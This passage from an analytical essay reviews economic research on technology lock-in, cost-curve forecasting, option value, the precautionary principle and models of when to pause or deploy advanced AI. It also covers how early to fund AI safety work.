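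Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history can leave people with a worse outcome than they could have had. They distinguish outcomes that nobody could have foreseen, or that would cost too much to fix, from those that people could have avoided at a reasonable cost. They doubt that avoidable cases are common and say nobody has demonstrated one.

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous proposed example of early chance events locking in a worse technology. The economic historian Paul David argued that it won largely because the first touch-typing schools and manuals happened to teach it, and that it then shut out the better Dvorak layout. Arthur's 1983 paper mentions reports that Dvorak was 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's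 advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%.

VHS is also a weak example of an inferior technology winning. Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for consumers, who wanted tapes long enough to hold a football game. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* nevertheless lists both QWERTY and VHS as examples.

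Puffert answers that the interesting cases involve poor foresight, so the fact that people with good foresight would have avoided them proves little. He considers the coal wagons a strong example of inefficiency but concedes that nobody worked out whether changing the law would have been worth the cost.

The critics are probably right that lock-in to an inferior technology is rarer than popular stories make it seem, though the dispute is over only a handful of cases. But their argument only works if the better option has an owner who can profit from it. A company can charge more for a keyboard that lets people type faster, but it usually can't charge strangers for sparing them a small risk of disaster, so the argument gives little reassurance about lock-in to a dangerous design.

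Governments can also cause lock-in. Puffert summarises Robin Cowan's argument that the dominant civilian nuclear reactor design came from submarines. The United States rushed it into use during the Cold War to show that nuclear technology had peaceful purposes. Engineers then gained experience with it, which kept it ahead of designs that might have turned out better.

### Music Lab: running history eight times

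In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment that ran several copies of a small market. They invited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, to a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads and ran independently of the others.

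The researchers measured each song's quality by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. In the worlds with counts, popular songs were more popular, unpopular songs were less popular, and the winners differed from world to world. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a given world.

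Social influence had limits, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The worlds differed more in a second version of the experiment, when the site listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. That rule change made the market as a whole less predictable, regardless of which songs benefited.

Salganik and Watts later tried a deliberate intervention with 12,207 participants. They reversed the popularity ranking, so visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall.

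Downloading a free song is very different from building a power station, and technologies, unlike songs, improve with use. Still, the experiments are direct evidence that chance early events can determine which of several options of similar quality succeeds, and that a large enough difference in quality tends to outweigh those events.

### Rivals and repeated inventions

If a company or country abandons a line of work, a rival may take it up, and often the rival is already close. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

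In a simple model, one group's restraint delays a discovery less when more groups are pursuing it. Suppose each of $n$ groups would take 20 years on average to make the discovery alone, with the same chance of success every year. The first success then comes after an average of $20/n$ years. With ten groups, the average wait is 2 years, and if one group withdraws, it rises to 2.2 years, a delay of less than three months. With two groups, if one withdraws, the average wait doubles from 10 years to 20.

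Ogburn and Thomas were looking for inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time, so their list doesn't show how many other inventions would have waited decades for a second inventor. People also disagree about when two inventions count as the same. The list is better evidence that many inventions had a replacement inventor than that nearly all did.

Rivals make it harder to restrict a technology early, unless they can agree to hold back together, but they can also make it easier to steer its development. JVC shared its VHS system with several major competitors, while Sony launched Betamax without major partners. JVC's allies helped VHS gain its early lead. A safer design could spread in the same way if rivals gain from adopting it.

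### The regularity of cost curves

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each of many past dates, they forecast later costs from the six years of data up to that date. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error of a forecast is

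$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. (The model works with the logarithm of cost and measures errors against the technology's usual yearly fluctuations.) The $\tau$ inside the brackets comes from random shocks piling up, and $\tau^2/m$ from misjudging the trend. With $m = 5$, the result is 60 at ten years and 200 at twenty. Taking square roots, the typical error grows by a factor of about 1.8 between the tenth year and the twentieth. In a chaotic system, an error that grew tenfold in the first ten years would grow another tenfold in the next ten.

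The real squared errors grew with time much as this formula predicts, but they were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond applied a version that allows for such runs to solar panels, whose inflation-adjusted price per watt had fallen from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. They forecast that prices would keep falling by roughly 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

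These results are less useful when a technology is new and nobody knows whether its cost will fall. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 technologies dropped from the study. Its costs rose, and for several decades experts' forecasts of them were too low by a factor of about three. Technologies that improved faster also had larger random fluctuations.

Regular trends help planners prepare, but they also suggest that a single intervention may only cause a delay. Suppose a one-time setback raises a technology's cost by 20% while the cost is falling by 10% a year. In Farmer and Lafond's model, shocks are permanent, so the technology stays a little under two years behind its old path. In the older model it improves on, the cost returns to its trend and the delay disappears. Slowing the yearly fall from 10% to 9% is a parameter change, and its effect accumulates, leaving the technology about two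 years behind after 20 years and about four years behind after 40.

Steering early between designs of similar merit looks more promising than trying to prevent a whole capability with one action. This assumes that a deliberate setback works like the random shocks in the data, which nobody has tested, but it fits the history of the railways. They would almost certainly have spread without Stephenson, though perhaps on a different gauge. Delaying a capability may still be valuable if people use the time to prepare.

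### The recent record of AI forecasts

AI progress has followed fairly steady trends in recent years, yet most forecasters underestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July.

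Even Todd, whose forecasts were bolder than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

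Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

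Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. In early 2025 he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Farmer and Lafond had found that longer records gave better forecasts of costs, but for AI the recent trend was more accurate. Because many of Todd's misses share a cause, they are not independent, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

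AI forecasting has improved quickly on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because people and AI systems that forecast other subjects well keep underestimating it. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts dispute that there is an anomaly.

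Accurate forecasts over a few months do not show skill at judging rare, distant events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a technological catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and ten years pass without one. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of about 90% and the second about 99%, so the evidence favours the second by odds of only 1.09 to 1. Both could have excellent records on elections, company revenues and benchmark scores, and still differ tenfold on the risk of catastrophe.

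## Acting now or waiting to learn more

When a catastrophe is rare, years without one provide little evidence about how likely it is. Laboratory tests, near misses and smaller accidents can be more informative, and a decision made after seeing such evidence may be better than one made today, provided people can still act on it.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision under uncertainty. In an example of their argument with invented numbers, a company wants to flood a valley for a reservoir worth 12. If left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20, and biologists will know which in a year. The untouched valley is worth 10 on average, so comparing averages favours flooding it now.

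If the company waits, however, it can flood the valley when it turns out to be worthless and leave it alone when it turns out to be valuable. Suppose the delay lowers the reservoir's value to 11. Waiting is then worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 11 + \tfrac12 \times 20 = 15.5$$

on average, which beats 12. Without the biologists' findings, waiting would be worth only 11. The findings therefore add 4.5, and they are useless to anyone who has already flooded the valley. That 4.5 is the option value of holding off. Henry's name for the general result was the irreversibility effect: a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

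Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to undo, which isn't always restriction. People often use it to argue for caution about new technologies, which may spread too far for anyone to recall them. Restrictions can also have irreversible effects. Robert Pindyck pointed out in 2000 that climate policy involves both problems. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, and a country can't get back the money it spent on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild. Likewise, a ban may scatter the engineers who understood a technology, and lifting a hold on a useful drug doesn't help people who died waiting for it.

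### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will cause a loss of 100. Restricting it now removes the danger but causes a loss of 6. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 10, so restricting the technology is better.

The alternative is to wait and see. If the technology is dangerous, there is an 80% chance that people find out in time to try a late restriction. This also costs 6, but it works only with probability $s$, because by then other things depend on the technology (the Collingridge dilemma again). The expected cost of waiting is

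$$0.1 \times \big[\,0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times \big(6 + (1-s) \times 100\big)\big] = 10.48 - 8s$$

The first term in the square brackets is for a danger that nobody notices in time, and the second is for one that people notice and try to stop.

If late restrictions work nine times out of ten, waiting costs 3.28, a little over half the cost of restricting now. The saving comes from the 90% of cases in which the technology is harmless and never restricted. If late restrictions work only three times out of ten, waiting costs 8.08 and restricting now is better. The two options cost the same when late restrictions work 56% of the time ($s = 0.56$).

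People can also change $s$. If spending 1 now on trained inspectors and emergency legal powers raised $s$ from 0.3 to 0.8, waiting would cost 4.08, or 5.08 including the preparation. That is less than the cost of either restricting now or waiting unprepared.

The best plan depends on the probability of danger, but less delicately than one might fear:

| Probability of danger | Restrict now | Wait unprepared ($s = 0.3$) | Prepare, then wait ($s = 0.8$) |
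|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| 5% | 6 | 4.04 | 3.04 |
| 10% | 6 | 8.08 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 6 | 16.16 | 9.16 |

Preparing is the cheapest plan for any probability between about 2.5% and 12%. Someone who thinks the danger is 3% likely and someone who thinks it is 12% likely could therefore agree to prepare, even though they would disagree if the only choice were whether to restrict the technology.

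The value of preparing depends heavily on noticing danger in time. If the chance of doing so fell from 80% to 60%, preparing would cost 6.56 and restricting now would be the better choice. If the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, the inspectors and legal powers don't help.

The example also favors early restriction by fixing its expected loss at 6. Suppose an early restriction has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent ban, which would give up benefits worth 50 if the technology is harmless. That raises the expected loss by 2.25 to 8.25, slightly more than waiting unprepared. A late restriction wouldn't give up these benefits, because in the example people impose it only on a technology they know is dangerous.

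### Does harm show up with time or with use?

The example simply assumes an 80% chance of finding out. Economists who make different assumptions about where the evidence would come from reach opposite conclusions about how fast a technology should spread.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some of them can't switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, people become more confident that none will. If $\mu$ is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, Bayes' rule gives

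$$\dot\mu = -\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu)$$

In their numerical example, $\mu$ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average ($\lambda = 0.05$). After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch once

$$\text{gain from the new technology this year} \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta \times \text{loss from being stuck with it}$$

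where $\eta$ is the chance of being stuck after a disaster, one half in the example. As $\mu$ falls and the new technology pulls ahead, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Suppose the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. By their formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years. Half should have switched by about year 35 and all of them by the early forties.

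If the new technology improves 1.8 points faster instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. When potential damages are large, faster improvement justifies slower adoption for two reasons. The damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. And when its benefits grow nearly as fast as people discount the future, most of their value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of it. Where a disaster would do less damage to a sector than the value the technology produces there, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

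Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. One remedy they analyse is to bar the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until it has a safer record, while letting other sectors use it.

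In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that bad news arrives at the same rate no matter how many people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and examines what happens if people discover harm only by using the technology.

His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ per period, and also a larger damage $d$ if the technology is harmful. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that takes place. If people can later abandon the technology, they should adopt it fully at once whenever

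$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d + \delta b}$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.) With $b = 1$, $d = 5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 32% probability of harm. Without learning, the limit would be 20%. At 30%, for example, adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that people will find the technology safe and keep using it, which is worth 0.63.

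If adoption is irreversible, both optimists and pessimists should move toward a partial trial. With the same numbers, someone who puts the chance of harm at 15% would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but should instead start at about 73% adoption. Someone who puts it at 22% would otherwise not adopt at all, but should start at about 44%. Under lab learning, Gans gets much the same result as Acemoglu and Lensman. When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning can be a reason to hold back but never a reason to speed up.

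The crux is therefore whether evidence of harm comes with time or with use. The two-period example shows how much this can matter. Add a fourth plan, a pause that costs 2 and keeps the technology out of use for one period. If laboratory tests would reveal a danger with the same 80% probability, people can then restrict the technology only when the tests find something, and the restriction works because the technology hasn't spread. The expected cost is

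$$2 + 0.08 \times 6 + 0.02 \times 100 = 4.48$$

which is less than the 5.08 for preparing and waiting. If harm shows up only in use, people learn nothing from the pause. They have spent 2 and face the same choice as before.

The right assumption probably varies from harm to harm. A drug or a building material behaves in tests much as it will elsewhere. Gans argues that harms involving human reactions are harder to test for. For example, generative AI may make school assessment more difficult at first but still improve learning over the longer term, and a social media algorithm may look harmless until many people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman anticipate this argument and say that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they concede that people may learn something from early use and that this could justify trials in a few sectors.

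Learning from use is less attractive for rare, high-impact risks than Gans's model suggests. In the model, a harm discovered early does at most one period of damage if adoption is reversible, but a catastrophe may leave nobody able to use the lesson. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends using small-scale experiments to look for harms while they can still be limited. Such experiments are good at finding common harms but can easily miss rare ones. If a harm occurs in one use out of 10,000, a trial with 1,000 uses has about a 10% chance of showing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 uses.

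*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A regulator faces a developer who may know more about the technology, and who either cares less about its harms than the public does or gains more from its success. In this model, the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer may scale up the technology in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in. If the developer chooses to stay below the cap, the public has little reason to worry, because even a developer who underrates the harm has seen a reason to keep the option of stopping.

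Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway. However, the model has a single developer and a regulator who can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. A speed limit that applies to only one of several rivals would lose much of its value.

### Precaution and extreme losses

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed to a mild version, under which they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version is hard to dispute, since spending money on precautions makes sense in the two-period example even at a 10% probability of danger.

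Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. In March 2023, an open letter from more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Acemoglu signed it. The letter came fairly close to these stronger versions, as it called for safety protocols that would make such systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Gans, in the Oman Observer's reprint of the op-ed, treats the letter as an application of the principle.

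The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restrictions also carry risks and nobody can prove the restrictions safe either. Japan may be an example. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the country shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, which caused more deaths than the accident.

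In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave a more mathematical argument for precaution. It is based on fat tails, meaning probabilities that fall slowly as the loss grows. Suppose a loss of 100 has a probability of 1%, and each doubling of the loss cuts the probability to a quarter. The contributions to the expected loss are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If each doubling only halves the probability, every size of loss contributes 1 and the total grows without limit, so the expected loss depends mostly on disasters too rare for anyone to have seen.

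Weitzman argued that limited data make fat tails difficult to rule out. The two estimates of the extra height that halves the chance of a Dutch flood, 21 and 25 centimetres, give a simple example of how uncertainty affects the estimated risk. Someone who thinks both equally likely should average the resulting probabilities. The average is about twice what the 21-centimetre figure implies at two metres above a known level, and between four and five times as high at four metres, because the 25-centimetre estimate accounts for more of the average at greater heights. Weitzman considered a whole range of possible spreads, and assumed that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under those assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost everything today to avoid the risk.

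He did not recommend that literally. Getting a finite answer requires capping the worst possible loss, and the answer then depends on the cap. William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about preferences and probabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports the more modest conclusion that any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even if the damages are small on average.

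Even if the tails are fat, both acting now and waiting may carry extreme risks. A technology that governments hold back might have stopped a pandemic, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require an oppressive state. If both options have an infinite expected loss, subtracting one loss from the other gives no answer.

One solution is to cut off both calculations at the same size of loss. In the fat-tailed example, each size of loss contributes 1. If a restriction halves those probabilities but adds new dangers a tenth as likely as the original ones, each size contributes 0.6, so the restriction lowers the total wherever the cut-off is. If the new dangers were six-tenths as likely, each size would contribute 1.1 and the restriction would raise the total. Whether the restriction helps therefore depends on how much it changes the probabilities, which can't be determined from Weitzman's argument.

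The worst outcomes of delaying the technology and of going ahead with it need not be equally bad, though. Unlike extinction, a delay can usually be reversed. It would be as bad only if it became permanent or if some other disaster happened in the meantime. This seems a good reason to worry more about the technology's worst outcomes than about those of a short pause, but the argument depends more on reversibility than on fat tails.

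### The cost of delay

Even a short delay does irreversible harm if people die waiting for technology that would have saved them. Bostrom (2026) makes an extreme version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without superintelligence.

His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years. After a successful launch, medicine would keep death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

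$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Since the choice is rarely between now and never, Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let the risk start at $p_0$ and fall at a continuous rate $r$, and let the yearly death rate be $m_0 = 1/40$ before a successful launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after it. The best time to launch is

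$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or immediately, if this comes out negative. An initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of 9.4 years. For an initial risk of 20%, it is eight months. In both cases the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, one more year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch.

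The best delay can depend heavily on assumptions about what people value. If the initial risk is 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is 14 years if people value all future years equally and 76 years if they discount the future by 3% a year. At the same discount rate, the best delay is 27 years if life after the launch is twice as good as life now.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study that system directly. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. This is plausible if researchers do make fast progress at that stage and developers are still able to stop. Neither is certain, and rushing to that point leaves others less time to prepare.

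Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today, and mostly only their own well-being. He suspects few people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks such a decision needs the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom never mentions. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality.

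Bostrom replied that he was working out one moral view among several and would not endorse it all things considered. He thinks real governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but people can care much more about the living than about the unborn and still regard the end of humanity as far worse than the deaths of the same number of individuals. In Bostrom's model, a one-in-five chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of one person in five.

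If the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives, the 2.5% death rate is replaced by the yearly risk of extinction from all other causes, set here at 0.1% only for illustration. With the same starting risk of 50%, falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch moves from 9 years away to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to just under 1%. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He warned that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept larger ones.

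All these calculations assume that a single decision maker controls the timing. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military programmes. A temporary moratorium might never end. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That seems right, because the best length of delay depends so heavily on the assumptions. The models are more convincing as evidence that delay has real downsides than as a way to choose a date.

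A pause can also be dangerous while it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the risk from a developer's future AI work, which safety research during a pause can reduce, with the risk from existing systems, which continues during the pause. Suppose the future risk is 10% and a month of research would cut it by a fiftieth, or 0.2 percentage points. A month's pause is worthwhile if existing systems add less than 0.2 points of risk during that month. This assumes the developer resumes at its old pace. If it gains computing power during the pause, it may go through the dangerous stages faster than it would have without the pause.

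## Which work to do early when the date is unknown

People preparing for the transition have to choose what to do first because money and skilled people are limited, some work goes out of date, and nobody knows how many years remain. Most writing on this question is about AI and comes from people who were deciding how to spend their own careers or a donor's money.

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He argued that the value of an hour of this work depends a great deal on when someone does it.

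One reason to wait is that people can't see distant threats clearly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. In his example, someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may then find that another risk was more important, that she should have worked on regulation, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. If she had started later, she could have made a better choice about what to work on.

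Four other considerations favour starting early:

- Course setting. A movement that is training specialists in one risk, when it needs generalists, loses less if it notices the mistake sooner.
- Self-improvement. A degree early in a career leaves more years in which to use it.
- Growth. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
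- Serial depth. Some work has stages that people can't do in parallel, just as builders can't put up a skyscraper's tenth storey before its ninth. Ord was least sure about this one. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

He guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. He therefore advised building up money, skills and influence first and leaving most of the specific research for later decades, except for early research that shows whether a risk is real or wins a field academic respect.

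This advice assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. Ord inferred from this that most of the risk from AI was something like 25 to 35 years away.

### Why early dates count for more than their probability

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added an opposing consideration. Each person already working on AI's dangers matters more if AI arrives soon, because only they can help. If it arrives late, many more people will have had time to work on those dangers.

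To see how much more, suppose that solving a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then raises the chance of success by a third, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another third. The chance of success $P$ rises with the logarithm of total effort $x$, so the value of a little more effort is inversely proportional to the total:

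$$P = a + c\,\ln x \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{dP}{dx} = \frac{c}{x}$$

Here $c$ is $1/\ln 1000$, or about 0.145. One more researcher-year adds 0.145 percentage points to the chance of success if the total is 100, and a tenth of that if the total is 1,000. If early arrival has a probability of 10% and leaves time for 100 researcher-years, while late arrival has a probability of 50% and leaves time for 1,000, early arrival is only a fifth as likely. An extra year of work aimed at it is still worth twice as much as one aimed at late arrival, because it adds ten times as much to the chance of success if it is needed.

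Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI arriving "later", in the 50 years after that. If $p$ is the probability of each case, $n$ the relevance of work done now, and $r$ the total effort each problem will receive before it needs a solution, the relative value of extra work is

$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{later}}} = \frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{soon}}}$$

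He got the inputs by asking researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight of them estimated the probabilities after a discussion. He had only five estimates for each of the other quantities, all made without discussion.

| Quantity | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by the deadline, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
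| Effort up to 2015, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much.

That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that effort on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Raising the total by 1% today then leaves it 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the comparison depends only on the probability of each case and the amount of past work, not on the time available. Past work matters because the same extra effort is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The result is 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

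Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. The inputs were a handful of researchers' guesses, which varied widely. Multiplying all the lowest estimates in the no-growth model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. The result also depends on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort. If it rose with the square root instead, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the two cases would be almost equal. Someone who doubts the numbers can still accept the more modest conclusion that a case several times less likely may deserve a similar amount of work.

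Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would neglect early dates because preparing for something unlikely usually looks foolish afterwards.

### A spending schedule from 2022

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how fast donors should spend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) They modeled a single funder with about $4 billion, who each year buys research, buys influence over AI developers, or saves. Savings grow, at first by 20% a year. Research goes out of date slowly, and influence fades with a half-life of under three years. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of research and influence combined, so additional spending helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.

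A computer searched for the schedule with the highest overall chance of success. The table shows average yearly spending up to 2030, as a share of the funder's money.

| Median date of AGI | Easy safety problem | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Actual spending was at most about 3%. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off, mostly because the curve is S-shaped. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades can let the money grow and get there later.

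The best spending rate also rose if other catastrophes seemed more likely to make the work pointless, or if returns to spending diminished more slowly. It fell if the funder's money was expected to grow more slowly, but stayed above 3%. A clear warning six months before AGI raised the overall chance of success by 36% relative to no warning, if the funder could spend a tenth of its money in that time. Surprisingly, the possibility of a warning was also a reason to spend faster beforehand. The best rate was also higher when research had to be done in sequence, which Cook and Corlouer could not fully explain.

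The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reported spending at least five minutes guessing the value of each, "sometimes no more". The model also leaves out research by people the funder doesn't pay, which Cook and Corlouer thought was probably its biggest weakness.

The model also assumes that savings grow smoothly, though real savings can disappear. The paper derives the $4 billion from its estimate of the money available to the effective altruism movement. More than half of that estimate, $17 billion, was Sam Bankman-Fried's money, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper was published.

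### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will transform the world. Its leverage is how much good a given effort would do if that forecast were correct, regardless of how likely it is. Many people who work on AI safety think short timelines have the most leverage, because the danger is greater and fewer people will have had time to help.

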